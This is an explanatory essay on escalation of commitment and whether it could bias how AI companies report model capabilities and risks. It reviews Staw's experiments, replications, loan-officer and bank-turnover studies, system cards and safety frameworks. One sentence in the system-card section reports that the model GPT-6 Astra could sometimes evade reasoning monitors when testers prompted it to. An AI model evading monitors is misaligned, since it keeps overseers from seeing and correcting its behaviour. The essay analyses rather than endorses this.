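# Escalation of commitment and how AI companies report capabilities and safety

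## What is escalation of commitment, and what do AI companies publish about their models?

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to continue a failing course of action, or to invest more in it, because one is already committed to it. The idea comes from research on organisations, and Barry Staw first tested it in a 1976 experiment. For example, the owner of an ageing car pays for a new gearbox and then, two months later, a new clutch, even though the remaining repairs will cost more than another car. Selling the car would mean admitting that the gearbox was a mistake. A business example is SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that had put billions of dollars into the office-rental company WeWork by 2019. When WeWork's plan to sell shares to the public collapsed that year, SoftBank paid for a rescue worth billions more. WeWork went bankrupt in 2023. De-escalation means reducing or ending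 commitment to a failing course of action.

The leaders of AI companies have publicly staked their firms on AI, and these companies publish much of what outsiders know about how well the models work and how dangerous they are. If commitment biases judgement, it could also bias what the companies publish. It is hard to establish whether this happens, partly because several other things look like escalation from the outside.

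The sunk-cost effect is the closest of these. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered, and the effect is the tendency to let it influence later decisions when it should not, as when someone sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. This tendency is one cause of escalation. A manager who inherits a predecessor's failing factory may feel it, since the money is equally unrecoverable, but she did not choose the factory. Researchers use the term personal responsibility for having made the original decision oneself, and much of the theory of escalation depends on it. According to the theory, people who made a choice want to show themselves or others that it was right (self-justification), and investing more preserves the chance that it will turn out well. A manager with career concerns, meaning an incentive to hide news that would lower others'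 opinion of her ability, may also keep a factory open even though she knows it is failing, because closing it would reveal her mistake to the board.

Persistence can also be correct. Suppose a company has spent $80 million on a plant, needs another $30 million to finish it, and expects the finished plant to earn $40 million. The company should finish it, because the project will then lose $70 million, while stopping now would lose $80 million. If the plant will earn only $20 million, finishing it raises the loss to $90 million, and the company should stop. The $80 million is gone either way, so the decision depends on the forecast, which is hard for outsiders to judge. SoftBank's rescue of WeWork looks like escalation partly because we now know how WeWork ended, but in 2019 a defender could have argued that the new money protected the value of the earlier investment. AI is harder still to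 judge, because one would expect years of heavy early losses whether the bet is good or bad.

Lying means stating what one believes to be false, but a committed leader may believe every word of an inflated forecast. A company can also mislead without saying anything false through selective reporting, which means publishing favourable results and leaving out unfavourable ones. Strictly, escalation concerns what people invest, so the claim that commitment also changes what they report needs separate evidence.

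### Model reports and safety frameworks

When a leading AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a model report, also called a model card or system card, which covers the model's tests, uses and limits. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), published at a conference in 2019, so that people could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. They intended each card to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). Their examples were a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments.

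OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) condenses into seven points. Most are favourable. For example, Astra resists misuse better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and stays more reliably within the limits that users set. OpenAI also monitors the reasoning that its models write out as they work, and one clearly unfavourable point is that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try. A system card can change after release. OpenAI (2026) amended this one on 22 September to note that it had updated some of the alignment tests, and again on 29 September to cover a new product.

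A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for testing models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation group METR, listed twelve companies with one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development. The 2025 text called for a halt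 to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

Thresholds do not bind every company in the same way. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also includes "alert thresholds", which should flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declined to promise to follow those recommendations alone. One of its thresholds is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which no test score measures directly. OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance for its automated tests, but the finding that a model has crossed a threshold also reflects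 "holistic judgment", which escalation of commitment might affect.

Test scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation gives low scores. OpenAI's framework commits the company to testing at the highest settings, with the best supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and to treating even that result as a lower bound. In a 2024 review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, but judged the risk of having seriously underestimated its models to be low.

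The way a test is run can change a model's score substantially. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, Astra scored 99.9% with an enhanced harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and 66% with the standard one, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said its harness changes two settings to match real-world use better, and that neither change targets this test. The form of the questions matters too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looks at OpenAI's report on an earlier model, o3. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, an ability that safety testers worry about, o3 scored 59%, the same as the still older o1. That version asked for one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later required models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored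 35%, an improvement that the easier version had hidden.

### Who writes and approves the reports, and where else leaders speak

At OpenAI, test results go into an internal Capabilities Report for a panel called the Safety Advisory Group. The company's leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms. The panel judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the panel. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. These rules cover the decision to release a model but don't specify who approves the wording of the public system card.

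Anthropic's policy is more explicit about who writes a different document, the Risk Report. The company publishes this report on its models as a group every three to six months. Company experts draft it and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

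So at both companies, the chief executive, who publicly speaks for the firm's bet on AI, also makes or helps make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable. This arrangement is ordinary in business, but it resembles the situation that worries escalation researchers, in which the person who made the original choice judges how it is going.

Outside evaluators, who test a model or review its safety evidence, are the obvious check on the developer's own assessment. OpenAI's framework provides for them when the company thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when it withholds important information from the public in a Risk Report on a highly capable model, or when the Trust asks for one. Laws in California and the European Union now add further duties. OpenAI prepares a separate model report to meet them, alongside the system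 card, under its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

Far more people hear about a model through its launch post, interviews and remarks to the press. The launch post is a sales document, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". TechSpot reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, marked the launch by declaring that the era of AGI had arrived. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. No capability threshold corresponds to Brockman's claim, and no test in a system card could refute it. Companies that sell shares to the public also make claims in investor filings, where a materially false statement can bring lawsuits and penalties. A leader can therefore be careful in one place and make sweeping claims in another, so a fair test of accuracy has to look at all of these sources.

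### Overstating progress and understating risk

A company overstates progress when it presents a model as more capable, more reliable or closer to some goal than the evidence supports. It understates risk when it presents the dangers as smaller, or the safeguards as stronger, than the evidence supports. People often call both "hype" or "spin", but the two can conflict, as Astra shows.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, cited that score as part of the evidence that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. It also explained that OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. Two days later, OpenAI listed the same score near the top of its launch post as one of the model's achievements. The score gives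 customers who want to find holes in their own software a reason to buy the model, but regulators have to consider what criminals could do with the same ability.

The perfect score alone gives too simple a picture of Astra's skill and danger. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have encountered the old flaws during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on it, against 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is still a very large advance, and during the test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

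A company that inflates its scores on dangerous abilities to impress customers also inflates the evidence that its model is dangerous, unless it gives different numbers to different audiences. Claims about good behaviour don't create this conflict. When OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model, meaning the one that most reliably does what people intend, the claim served both to sell the product and to reassure the regulator. If commitment distorts reports, a company's own interests would do the least to prevent distortion in claims like this.

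A committed leader might not want to hear that the product falls short, that the investment may not pay, or that the product may be dangerous. OpenAI's own launch tables show a mild shortfall, with Astra scoring 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 65.0%. The investment fails to pay if revenue never covers the cost of chips, data centres and staff. This can happen even to a company with a good product, because competition can push prices below cost while the models keep improving. The evidence would appear in company accounts and investor filings, not in benchmarks. OpenAI began to report possible danger on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra.

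Danger fits the theory of escalation less well than disappointment or financial loss. A product that doesn't work or never earns back its cost suggests that the investment was a mistake, whereas a dangerous product may suggest that the company was right to invest in powerful AI, and a leader could announce the danger with some pride. The danger becomes bad news for the leader when it forces a delay, prompts regulators to step in, or contradicts a promise that the company could build such systems safely.

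## Do people who chose a failing course put more into it?

People who chose a failing course sometimes put more into it than people who inherited one, but experimenters have had trouble reproducing the effect. The idea rests largely on the experiment in Staw's 1976 paper *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*.

Staw gave 240 business students the case of Adams & Smith, a fictional company with falling profits, and asked them to play an executive in charge of its research money. Half the students read about the company's two divisions, consumer products and industrial products, chose which should get an extra $10 million, and wrote a short defence of their choice. The other half learned that another executive had already chosen. All the students then saw how both divisions had done over the next five years. Half of each group saw that the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money,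 and the rest saw the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Staw had made up the results and assigned them at random, so the students who saw failure had chosen no worse than those who saw success.

On average, the division that had received the first $10 million got these shares of the new $20 million:

| Who made the first choice | The division then did well | The division then did badly |
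|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Another executive | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

The claim about escalation depends on the interaction between the two factors, with responsibility mattering more after bad results than after good ones. Students who had picked the division themselves gave it $0.83 million more than other students did when it had done well, and $3.64 million more when it had done badly. They gave 65% of the new money to a failing division they had picked, while students gave 47% to one that someone else had picked.

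Nobody can say how much a student ought to have given. A struggling division may need the money more, and even students who had inherited the failure gave it slightly more than students who had inherited a success gave theirs. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) explain in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* that researchers therefore use people who did not make the first choice as the benchmark. These people should have a more or less impartial view of the trouble, so anything the responsible group gives beyond what they give counts as escalation.

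### Which causes hold up

Staw's explanation was self-justification. Another comes from prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. On this account, someone who made the investment sees the bad results as a personal loss and takes more risk to recover it, while a newcomer has not lost anything yet.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, statistically pooled the results of many studies. It supported personal responsibility as a cause of escalation and found that a threat to the decision-maker's ego was among the strongest causes. Having preferred the chosen option from the start slightly increased escalation.

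That small effect matters because preference, rather than responsibility, could explain Staw's result. Students who pick the consumer division mostly think it is the better one, whereas students who inherit the choice will often disagree with it. The first group may give more later because they still like the division. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey tested this in 2009 and found that preference accounted for the whole effect of responsibility. Sleesman's team thought the preference effect was too weak to do so. They also compared studies in which people really made the first choice with studies in which the experimenter merely told them they had made it, and found no difference in escalation. This counts against the preference explanation, since people should like an assigned choice less. Doerflinger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*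 that it is also a problem for the responsibility explanation, because people who really chose should feel more responsible than people who were only told they had.

A meta-analysis is limited by the quality of the studies in it. Most of these experiments used imaginary money, and if journals rejected experiments that found no effect, the pooled effects are too large. New attempts to repeat Staw's experiment are better evidence of whether the effect is real.

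### Attempts to repeat the result

The clearest failed replication came from Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021). They translated Staw's case into Polish, recruited 425 people and analysed the answers of 365, after dropping those who had rushed through the survey or taken far too long. Whether participants had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference. The interaction central to Staw's claim was also absent (F = 0.15, when chance alone tends to produce a value of about 1). Participants gave more to whichever division was doing well. Białek and colleagues call this consistent with Staw, but his students tended to give more to divisions that were doing badly.

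Defenders of the theory can point out that the Polish team didn't ask participants to defend their first choice in writing, as Staw did. The team dropped this step because Staw's hypothesis doesn't mention it and because writing out reasons also improves memory of the case. But if people escalate to justify themselves, writing a justification could well strengthen the effect. Executives who have argued for their strategy in speeches and letters to shareholders are closer in this respect to Staw's students than to the Polish participants.

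Sample size is a problem for both studies. With about 90 people in each of its four groups, the Polish study could reliably detect a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between people who had chosen the failing division and people who had inherited it, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. Staw had about 60 people in each group, and significant effects found in studies that small tend to be overestimates.

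An earlier German version of the case also found little difference. Schultze and colleagues asked 269 students to each divide €8 million in the second round. Before deciding, most of them chose which background reports and expert opinions they would like to consult, although the experimenters never let them read any. Among these students, those who had made the first choice gave a failing division €3.74 million on average (47% of the money), and those who had not gave it €3.60 million (45%). Staw had found 65% and 47%. Two other groups made the first choice but skipped the step of picking reports. They gave €4.72 million to a failing division and €3.68 million to a successful one, which looks more like escalation. But the experiment had no group that skipped this step without having made the first choice, so it can't show how much of the difference came from responsibility and how much from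 the belief that a struggling division needs help.

Later experiments by the same team did find that students responsible for a failure put in more money than other students. They did not seek out reports that supported their decision, but they rated reports in favour of reinvesting more highly than other students did, which partly explained the extra money. If executives behave the same way, a leader could commission every difficult test and still misjudge the results.

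Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, redesigned the experiment to fit the standards of experimental economics, which normally require real payments and forbid deceiving participants. They varied who had made the first investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether the news came with a financial gain or loss. People reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had been responsible for the investment. Men and women also reacted differently. Responsibility mattered in this experiment, but its effect seems to depend on conditions that Staw's design didn't separate.

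The remaining direct evidence is mixed. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a replication atlas run by the open-research group FORRT, lists the Polish study as failed and a 2022 paper by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. The 2022 paper tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and the first of its two experiments found no evidence that the effect was stable over time. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in June 2025, found "partial support" for Staw. This replication was preregistered, so the researchers had fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

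### A test with real odds

The best evidence for a responsibility effect comes from a card game. Doerflinger and colleagues had 49 people at a German university play 150 hands of simplified poker against a computer for a bonus of up to about €8. Each hand came with 150 points. Spending 50 revealed another card, and the player could then quit with the remaining 100 or spend them to play to the end. A win returned 300 points and a loss returned nothing.

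This design solves the problem with Staw's because the right choice is known. If the chance of losing is *p* and ties are rare enough to ignore, playing on is worth 300 × (1 − *p*) points on average. Quitting is worth 100, so a player should continue whenever the chance of losing is below two-thirds, regardless of who made the first payment.

In a third of the hands, the player decided whether to make the first payment. In the rest, one of two computer "advisors" decided. One invested at random, and the other invested only when the odds were good. Players had also said beforehand whether they would invest in each hand, so the researchers could take preference into account. At the same odds and stated preference, players were most likely to continue with hands they had started themselves, less likely when the good advisor had started the hand, and least likely when the random one had. In a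 third, preregistered experiment, the responsibility effect appeared again, and people also reinvested more when the game described outcomes as losses.

This is fairly strong evidence that responsibility has an effect beyond that of preference. It isn't conclusive, because a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how strong a preference is, and players may have felt more strongly about the hands they chose to play. Other experiments with real money have contradicted this result. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) found no effect of responsibility, but their participants made the first investment without knowing its cost or its chance of success. Doerflinger's team suggests that people who can't judge a decision when they make it may not feel that its failure reflects on them.

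Responsibility probably makes people somewhat more likely to persist, but by much less than Staw's 18-percentage-point gap suggests, and in some settings by too little to detect. Even where the effect appears, self-justification may not explain it. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester) summarises two experiments by Lee and colleagues (2024), in which people escalated most for goals they had set themselves, less for goals that others assigned to them and least for goals they inherited. Self-justification theory predicts this order, but felt responsibility did not explain it.

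Nearly all of these participants were students or volunteers whose involvement with the imaginary company ended with the experiment. A chief executive who has spent ten years and many billions on one idea is much more responsible for it, which could make the effect larger, though having advisers, a board and time to think could make it smaller. The experiments can't show which of these influences is stronger, and the effect varies too much to predict what a particular executive will do.

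### Does an audience make it worse?

Staw's students made their choices on paper, whereas the leaders of AI companies made theirs in front of employees, investors and the press. Publicity might make it harder to back down, and some early work supports this. Fox and Staw (1979) found that people playing administrators stuck to a policy more firmly when their jobs were insecure and others had resisted the policy, and Brockner, Rubin and Lang (1981) found that an audience affected how long people kept investing in a losing situation. But Sleesman's team complained in 2012 that researchers had neglected such social causes.

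Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, studied this question in three preregistered experiments. The idea came from executives in their classes, who had vigorously defended their own decisions to escalate. They argued that abandoning a commitment does political damage, especially in diplomacy, and that the usual advice to ignore sunk costs leaves this damage out. The researchers recruited 3,888 people and analysed data from the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks.

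The first experiment asked 429 people to judge a chief executive whose company had finished 90% of the work on a product when a competitor launched a better one. In one version the executive paid to finish the inferior product, and in the other the executive abandoned it to limit the company's losses. Participants rated the persistent executive higher on integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The difference in ratings of ability was smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants also found the persistent executive funnier, so part of the result may reflect a generally favorable view of people who don't give up.

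In the second experiment, 602 people read the same story, learned whether another person had chosen to persist or to stop, and then decided how much of a small bonus to send that person. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the recipient could in principle return part of it, so sending money was a bet on the recipient's honesty. People sent 60% of their bonus to someone who had persisted and 47% to someone who had stopped, a relative difference of 29%. The other person was fictitious, and the experimenters randomly assigned which choice each participant read about, so the choice itself must have caused the difference.

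The third experiment put 1,589 people in the decision-maker's position. Those who chose to finish the product later offered to return 35% of the money they received, compared with 31% among those who stopped, so the observers were partly right to trust them. The researchers also told some participants that the other player would see their decision and might send more or less money because of it, and told the rest that nobody would see it. Being watched made almost no difference, as the odds of escalating were 1.05 times as high in public as in private (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32).

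That interval leaves room for a modest effect in either direction. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may already imagine an audience, so that adding a real one changes little. The audience was also a single anonymous stranger with a few cents to give, whereas an executive faces people who can resign, sell their shares or write an unflattering profile. Older claims about social pressure are also uncertain. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt in 2021 to replicate the effects of holding decision-makers accountable.

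The experiment varied whether the second decision, to continue or stop, was public or private. This makes it a poor match for the question about AI leaders in a more basic way, because a leader who has staked a firm on AI made the first decision in public and has often repeated it since. None of the three experiments varied whether the first decision was public. They do show that audiences can reward persistence, which, like career concerns, gives a leader who privately expects a project to fail a reason to keep funding it.

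### When persistence is reasonable

Critics of this research argue that much of what it calls escalation is sensible, because real projects rarely fail clearly. Results fall short of expectations, but not by enough to make stopping the obvious choice, and a few bad years may mean very little.

Some arithmetic shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a manager believes that a project has a 70% chance of being sound. A sound project has a bad year 40% of the time, and an unsound one has a bad year 80% of the time. After one bad year the chance that the project is sound falls to 54%:

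0.7 × 0.4 ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54

Suppose another year costs $10 million and will bring in $25 million if the project is sound but nothing if it isn't. Continuing is then worth about $13.5 million on average, so the manager should pay. After a second bad year, the chance that the project is sound is 37% and continuing is worth only $9.2 million, so he should stop. By the same calculation, a colleague who started out 90% sure should keep paying through three bad years and stop after the fourth. She handles the evidence as well as he does, but to an outsider she looks like she is wasting money on a failing project. Since people tend to start projects they believe in, those responsible for a project will often resemble her.

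The objection also applies to projects like the $80 million plant, which lose money overall but are worth finishing because the remaining cost is low. Some experiments on sunk costs raised both the amount already spent and the share of the work done, so it was hard to tell which made people continue.

The usual reply is that the experiments compare two groups given the same figures, so the comparison doesn't depend on stopping being the right choice. The noise in the feedback and the remaining cost are the same for both groups, so neither explains why the group that made the first decision spends more. Earlier researchers also offered people nearly the same choice as the one about the nearly finished product in the trust experiments, but with no money already spent. Over 85% declined to invest, according to Dorison and colleagues, so most people did not think the product was worth the remaining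 cost.

The reply is weaker against the colleague who started out 90% sure. Comparing people who chose a course with people who inherited it doesn't remove differences in their initial beliefs, which is the preference problem again. The card game avoids this problem better, because players could work out the odds from the cards on the table, and their confidence in a hand couldn't change those odds. Players still continued too often with bad hands. They also quit too often with good ones. On the good hands, feeling responsible improved their decisions by keeping them in the game, and a general rule to stop sooner would have cost them money.

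Managers can wrongly abandon a promising project or persist with a failing one, and making either mistake can push them towards the other. Nickel and colleagues studied this in two experiments with 302 innovation managers. Those who had wrongly abandoned a promising project expected to regret dropping the next one, which made them more likely to continue with it if they tended to focus on gains. Those who had persisted with a failing project expected to regret continuing with the next one, which made them less likely to escalate unless they were strongly focused on avoiding losses.

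Unlike a poker player, an AI company's leaders can't calculate their odds, in this case the chance that the next generation of models will pay for its data centres. They presumably also started out more confident than most people, since they chose to found an AI company. If such a leader keeps investing after a disappointing year, we can't tell from the decision alone whether the cause is escalation or a confident forecast. Stronger evidence of escalation would be that the leader judged the same evidence more favourably than equally confident people who had not made the original bet.

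## Do people also misreport decisions they own?

People sometimes hide bad news about their own decisions. The best evidence comes from a bank whose loan officers kept quiet about failing borrowers until a colleague was about to take over their files. This evidence suggests they were protecting their careers. The motives of senior executives are harder to establish, because researchers can rarely find out what an executive knew when a report went out.

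In the classic experiment, *Responses to Failure* (Caldwell and O'Reilly, 1982), participants faced a decision that had turned out badly and selected which information about it other people would see. Those who had chosen the course of action themselves reported more selectively and gave a more flattering picture than those who had had no choice.

The participants may have wanted to look competent to their readers, or they may have convinced themselves that the good news was the part that mattered. The experiment doesn't show which. In later work by Schultze and colleagues, students who picked reports for their own use did not favour supportive ones, so perhaps people filter information more for an audience than for themselves. But the two experiments differ too much for a firm comparison. Researchers have also had trouble repeating Staw's result, which is a reason for caution about a role-play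 from the same period.

Software projects offer evidence from real work, since their managers regularly report on them to senior staff. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2002, online 2015) distinguishes two ways these reports can be wrong. The manager may misjudge the state of the project, or may judge it correctly and then make it sound better. In the paper's model, the two together can put the reported status very far from the truth, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the deliberate misreporting.

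Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, surveyed project managers about how often they slant their reports. The managers said they did so 60% of the time, and were twice as likely to slant a report optimistically as pessimistically. So roughly a third of the slanted reports made a project look worse than its manager believed it was. Self-justification gives no reason to do that, but a manager might do it to get more staff or an easier target. We can't tell from the survey how common self-justification is, because a manager who sincerely believes an inflated report won't count it as slanted.

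### Loan officers who kept quiet

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) uses a large multinational bank's internal records of its lending to small and medium-sized companies in Argentina. The records cover 100 loan officers and 1,248 borrowers between December 1997 and December 2004. Each company had a single loan officer, who recommended how much the bank should lend to it and every month rated its chances of repaying. She could give a 1 (the safest), a 2 or a 3, while the bank kept 4 and 5 for companies already in default or foreclosure. A poor rating for a company she had been lending to for two years therefore also cast doubt on her lending.

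The bank recommended that no officer keep a company for more than three years. Officers did not always move on time, but the rule had a strong effect. In the first two and a half years, the chance that a company would change officers in any given month was below 5%. Once a pairing reached its 34th month, the chance that it would end within three months was 58%. An officer could anticipate the change, and she knew that her successor would soon be rating the same company.

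If the ratings were informative, companies rated 2 should have defaulted more often than companies rated 1. At the end of an officer's first year with a company, the gap in default rates was 20 percentage points. It was zero by the end of the second year and 28 points by the end of the third, when the handover was close. These figures adjust for the ratings that other banks were giving the same companies at the time.

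The errors were consistently too favorable. Over the first two years, officers increasingly gave good ratings to companies that later defaulted, and in the third year they downgraded those companies. Most ratings were 1s throughout, so the average moved by only about an eighth of a standard deviation that year, and a reader who looked only at the overall level of the ratings would hardly have noticed that anything had been missing.

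The rotation rule allows a causal reading because the expected date of a handover depended only on when the officer had first taken on the company. Companies joined an officer's list at different times, so neither a recession nor a bad year in one industry could explain why ratings improved as each separate date approached. Hertzberg and colleagues also checked several other explanations:

- The companies themselves might have changed. But the typical company borrowed from seven banks, and the other banks' ratings did not shift as the date approached.
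- Officers might have collected better information in the third year. But the bank also had a computer rating, which used accounts and repayment history that officers had to gather every month, and it was no more accurate in the third year than before.
- A new officer might have damaged the company, for example by cutting its credit, and the old officer might have foreseen this. But ratings improved just as much when the old officer ended up keeping the company.
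- Officers might simply have got to know their borrowers. But then accuracy should have risen steadily, whereas it fell for two years, rose in the third and stopped rising once the date had passed.

The study covers one bank and can't show how officers would have behaved without a rotation rule. It is still much stronger evidence than the role-play, because the officers had real jobs to lose and later defaults showed which ratings had been right.

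It also suggests that the officers knew about the trouble before they reported it. An officer who has sincerely talked herself into trusting a borrower should not start rating that borrower accurately just because a colleague is due to take over. The officers were already gathering the figures every month, so the simpler explanation is that they had been withholding what they knew. The records don't rule out another explanation, that the prospect of a check made them look harder at facts they had been avoiding.

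### What it cost to admit bad news

Hertzberg and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they measured an officer's standing by the number of companies the bank assigned to her. An officer who downgraded a company in her third year with it went on to manage 15% fewer companies. An officer who did so in her first six months with a company had no such reduction. An officer's standing fell further if her successor made the downgrade than if she made it herself. The drop was two to four times as large according to the paper's introduction, and four to five times as large according to its detailed results.

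An officer with bad news therefore did best to keep quiet until shortly before someone was due to check, and then report it. The officers seem to have understood this, since downgrades were about ten times as common in the six months before an expected handover as in the six months after it.

The researchers' model explains these penalties, and some made-up numbers show how it works. Suppose that the bank thinks an officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled officer's loans turn out sound 80% of the time and an unskilled officer's 20% of the time. When a loan is going bad, a skilled officer notices 60% of the time and an unskilled one 40%. If the officer who made a loan reports that it is going bad, the chance that she is skilled falls from 50% to 27%:

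0.2 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27

Noticing the problem counts in her favour, but less than having made the loan counts against her. If her successor reports it instead, and the bank concludes that she missed it, the chance that she is skilled falls to 14%. Reporting it raises the chance that the successor is skilled to 60%, because the successor did not make the loan.

The incentive to hide bad news disappears if noticing trouble is a better sign of skill than avoiding it. If skilled officers notice a bad loan 90% of the time and unskilled ones only 10%, an officer who reports her own bad loan raises her estimated chance of being skilled to 69%. In an AI company, the staff who test models for danger are closer to this case, since finding a danger is their job. A chief executive who has promised that the company can build such models safely is closer to the case where avoiding trouble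 is the better sign of skill.

Waiting also gave the officer a chance that the problem would go away. Even among companies with a rating of 3, about half did not default in the following year, so an officer who kept quiet might never have to explain anything.

Older officers provide the best clue to the motive. The oldest quarter, those over 38, did not change their ratings as a handover approached, and downgrades had no clear effect on their later careers. They had made loans too, so self-justification would not explain why they behaved differently from younger officers. Career concerns would, because the bank had already formed an opinion of the older officers. The comparison is only suggestive because the bank did not assign companies to officers at random, although older and younger officers managed borrowers of similar size and rating.

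Misreporting was also worse for the companies to which an officer had expanded lending the most. Either motive could explain this, since the officer had more to justify and more to lose. But the outgoing officers' last ratings predicted default just as well as their successors' first ratings. If responsibility had distorted what officers believed, and not only what they reported, the successors should have been more accurate, though being new to the companies may have offset some of that advantage. The study is good evidence for career concerns but gives little support to self-justification.

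The bank's lending to these companies rose by 41%, relative to lending by other banks, as the handover approached and ratings became honest. Hertzberg and colleagues think this happened because the bank could now tell its good borrowers from its bad ones. Withholding news had lost the bank business with sound companies as well as money on unsound ones.

Rotation may work less well where nobody can verify the information. *Costs of Job Rotation*, another study of loan officers, points out that a bank then can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan, so officers put in less effort. A judgement about whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold can also be hard to verify, and a successor might disagree with it even if nobody had hidden anything.

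### When a new leader takes over

Loan officers are junior staff who have reason to impress their bosses. Evidence about senior leaders comes mostly from changes in a company's accounts after they leave. Banks are convenient to study because their executives must regularly estimate future losses. A provision is money a bank sets aside for expected loan losses. When a bank writes off a loan, it admits that the loan has lost its value.

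*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years to see whether Staw's laboratory result held in real companies. Provisions for bad loans and write-offs tended to follow the departure of senior managers. High provisions and write-offs did not predict that managers would leave, which is evidence against the explanation that boards were simply dismissing managers for bad loans already visible in the accounts.

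Staw's theory predicts this, because the new managers had no past decision to justify. Career concerns would also explain it, because their reputations weren't tied to the old loans. The new managers may also have used what accountants call a big bath, in which a new leader reports exaggerated losses at once, lets the predecessor take the blame, and shows better profits in later years. Or boards may have known privately about the bad loans and replaced the previous managers for that reason. The order of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

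India's government-owned banks avoid this last problem. Their chief executives must leave at 60, the retirement age for all government employees, so a bank's performance doesn't affect when they go. In *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019) compared banks after 79 of these departures, from 2002 onwards, with similar government-owned banks that kept their chief in the same quarter. Provisions rose by 8.5% relative to income in the new chief's first quarter, and lending fell by 7% during the year of the change. The extra provisions were mostly for loans that did later go bad, which is evidence against a "big bath", in which new chiefs exaggerate the losses they inherit.

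Sarkar and colleagues think that the new chiefs did not yet know how risky the existing loans were, and that they set aside more and lent less so that a predecessor's mistakes would not damage them. They reject the explanation that the new chiefs were revealing what the old ones had hidden. If that were true, one would expect the new chiefs to cut off borrowers whom their predecessors had kept afloat with fresh loans, but such cuts did not account for the fall in lending. The banks' shares also lost 1.7% over the three days around the new chief's first results, whereas earlier studies had found that investors reward banks for recognising losses honestly.

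The share prices are not strong enough evidence for this argument, because investors should also mark a bank down when they learn that its loans are worse than they had thought. Whatever their motive, the new chiefs recognised future losses that the accounts had not yet reflected. But the study does not show that the old chiefs had misreported anything, because an honest chief who knew the borrowers well and expected them to recover would have left the same accounts.

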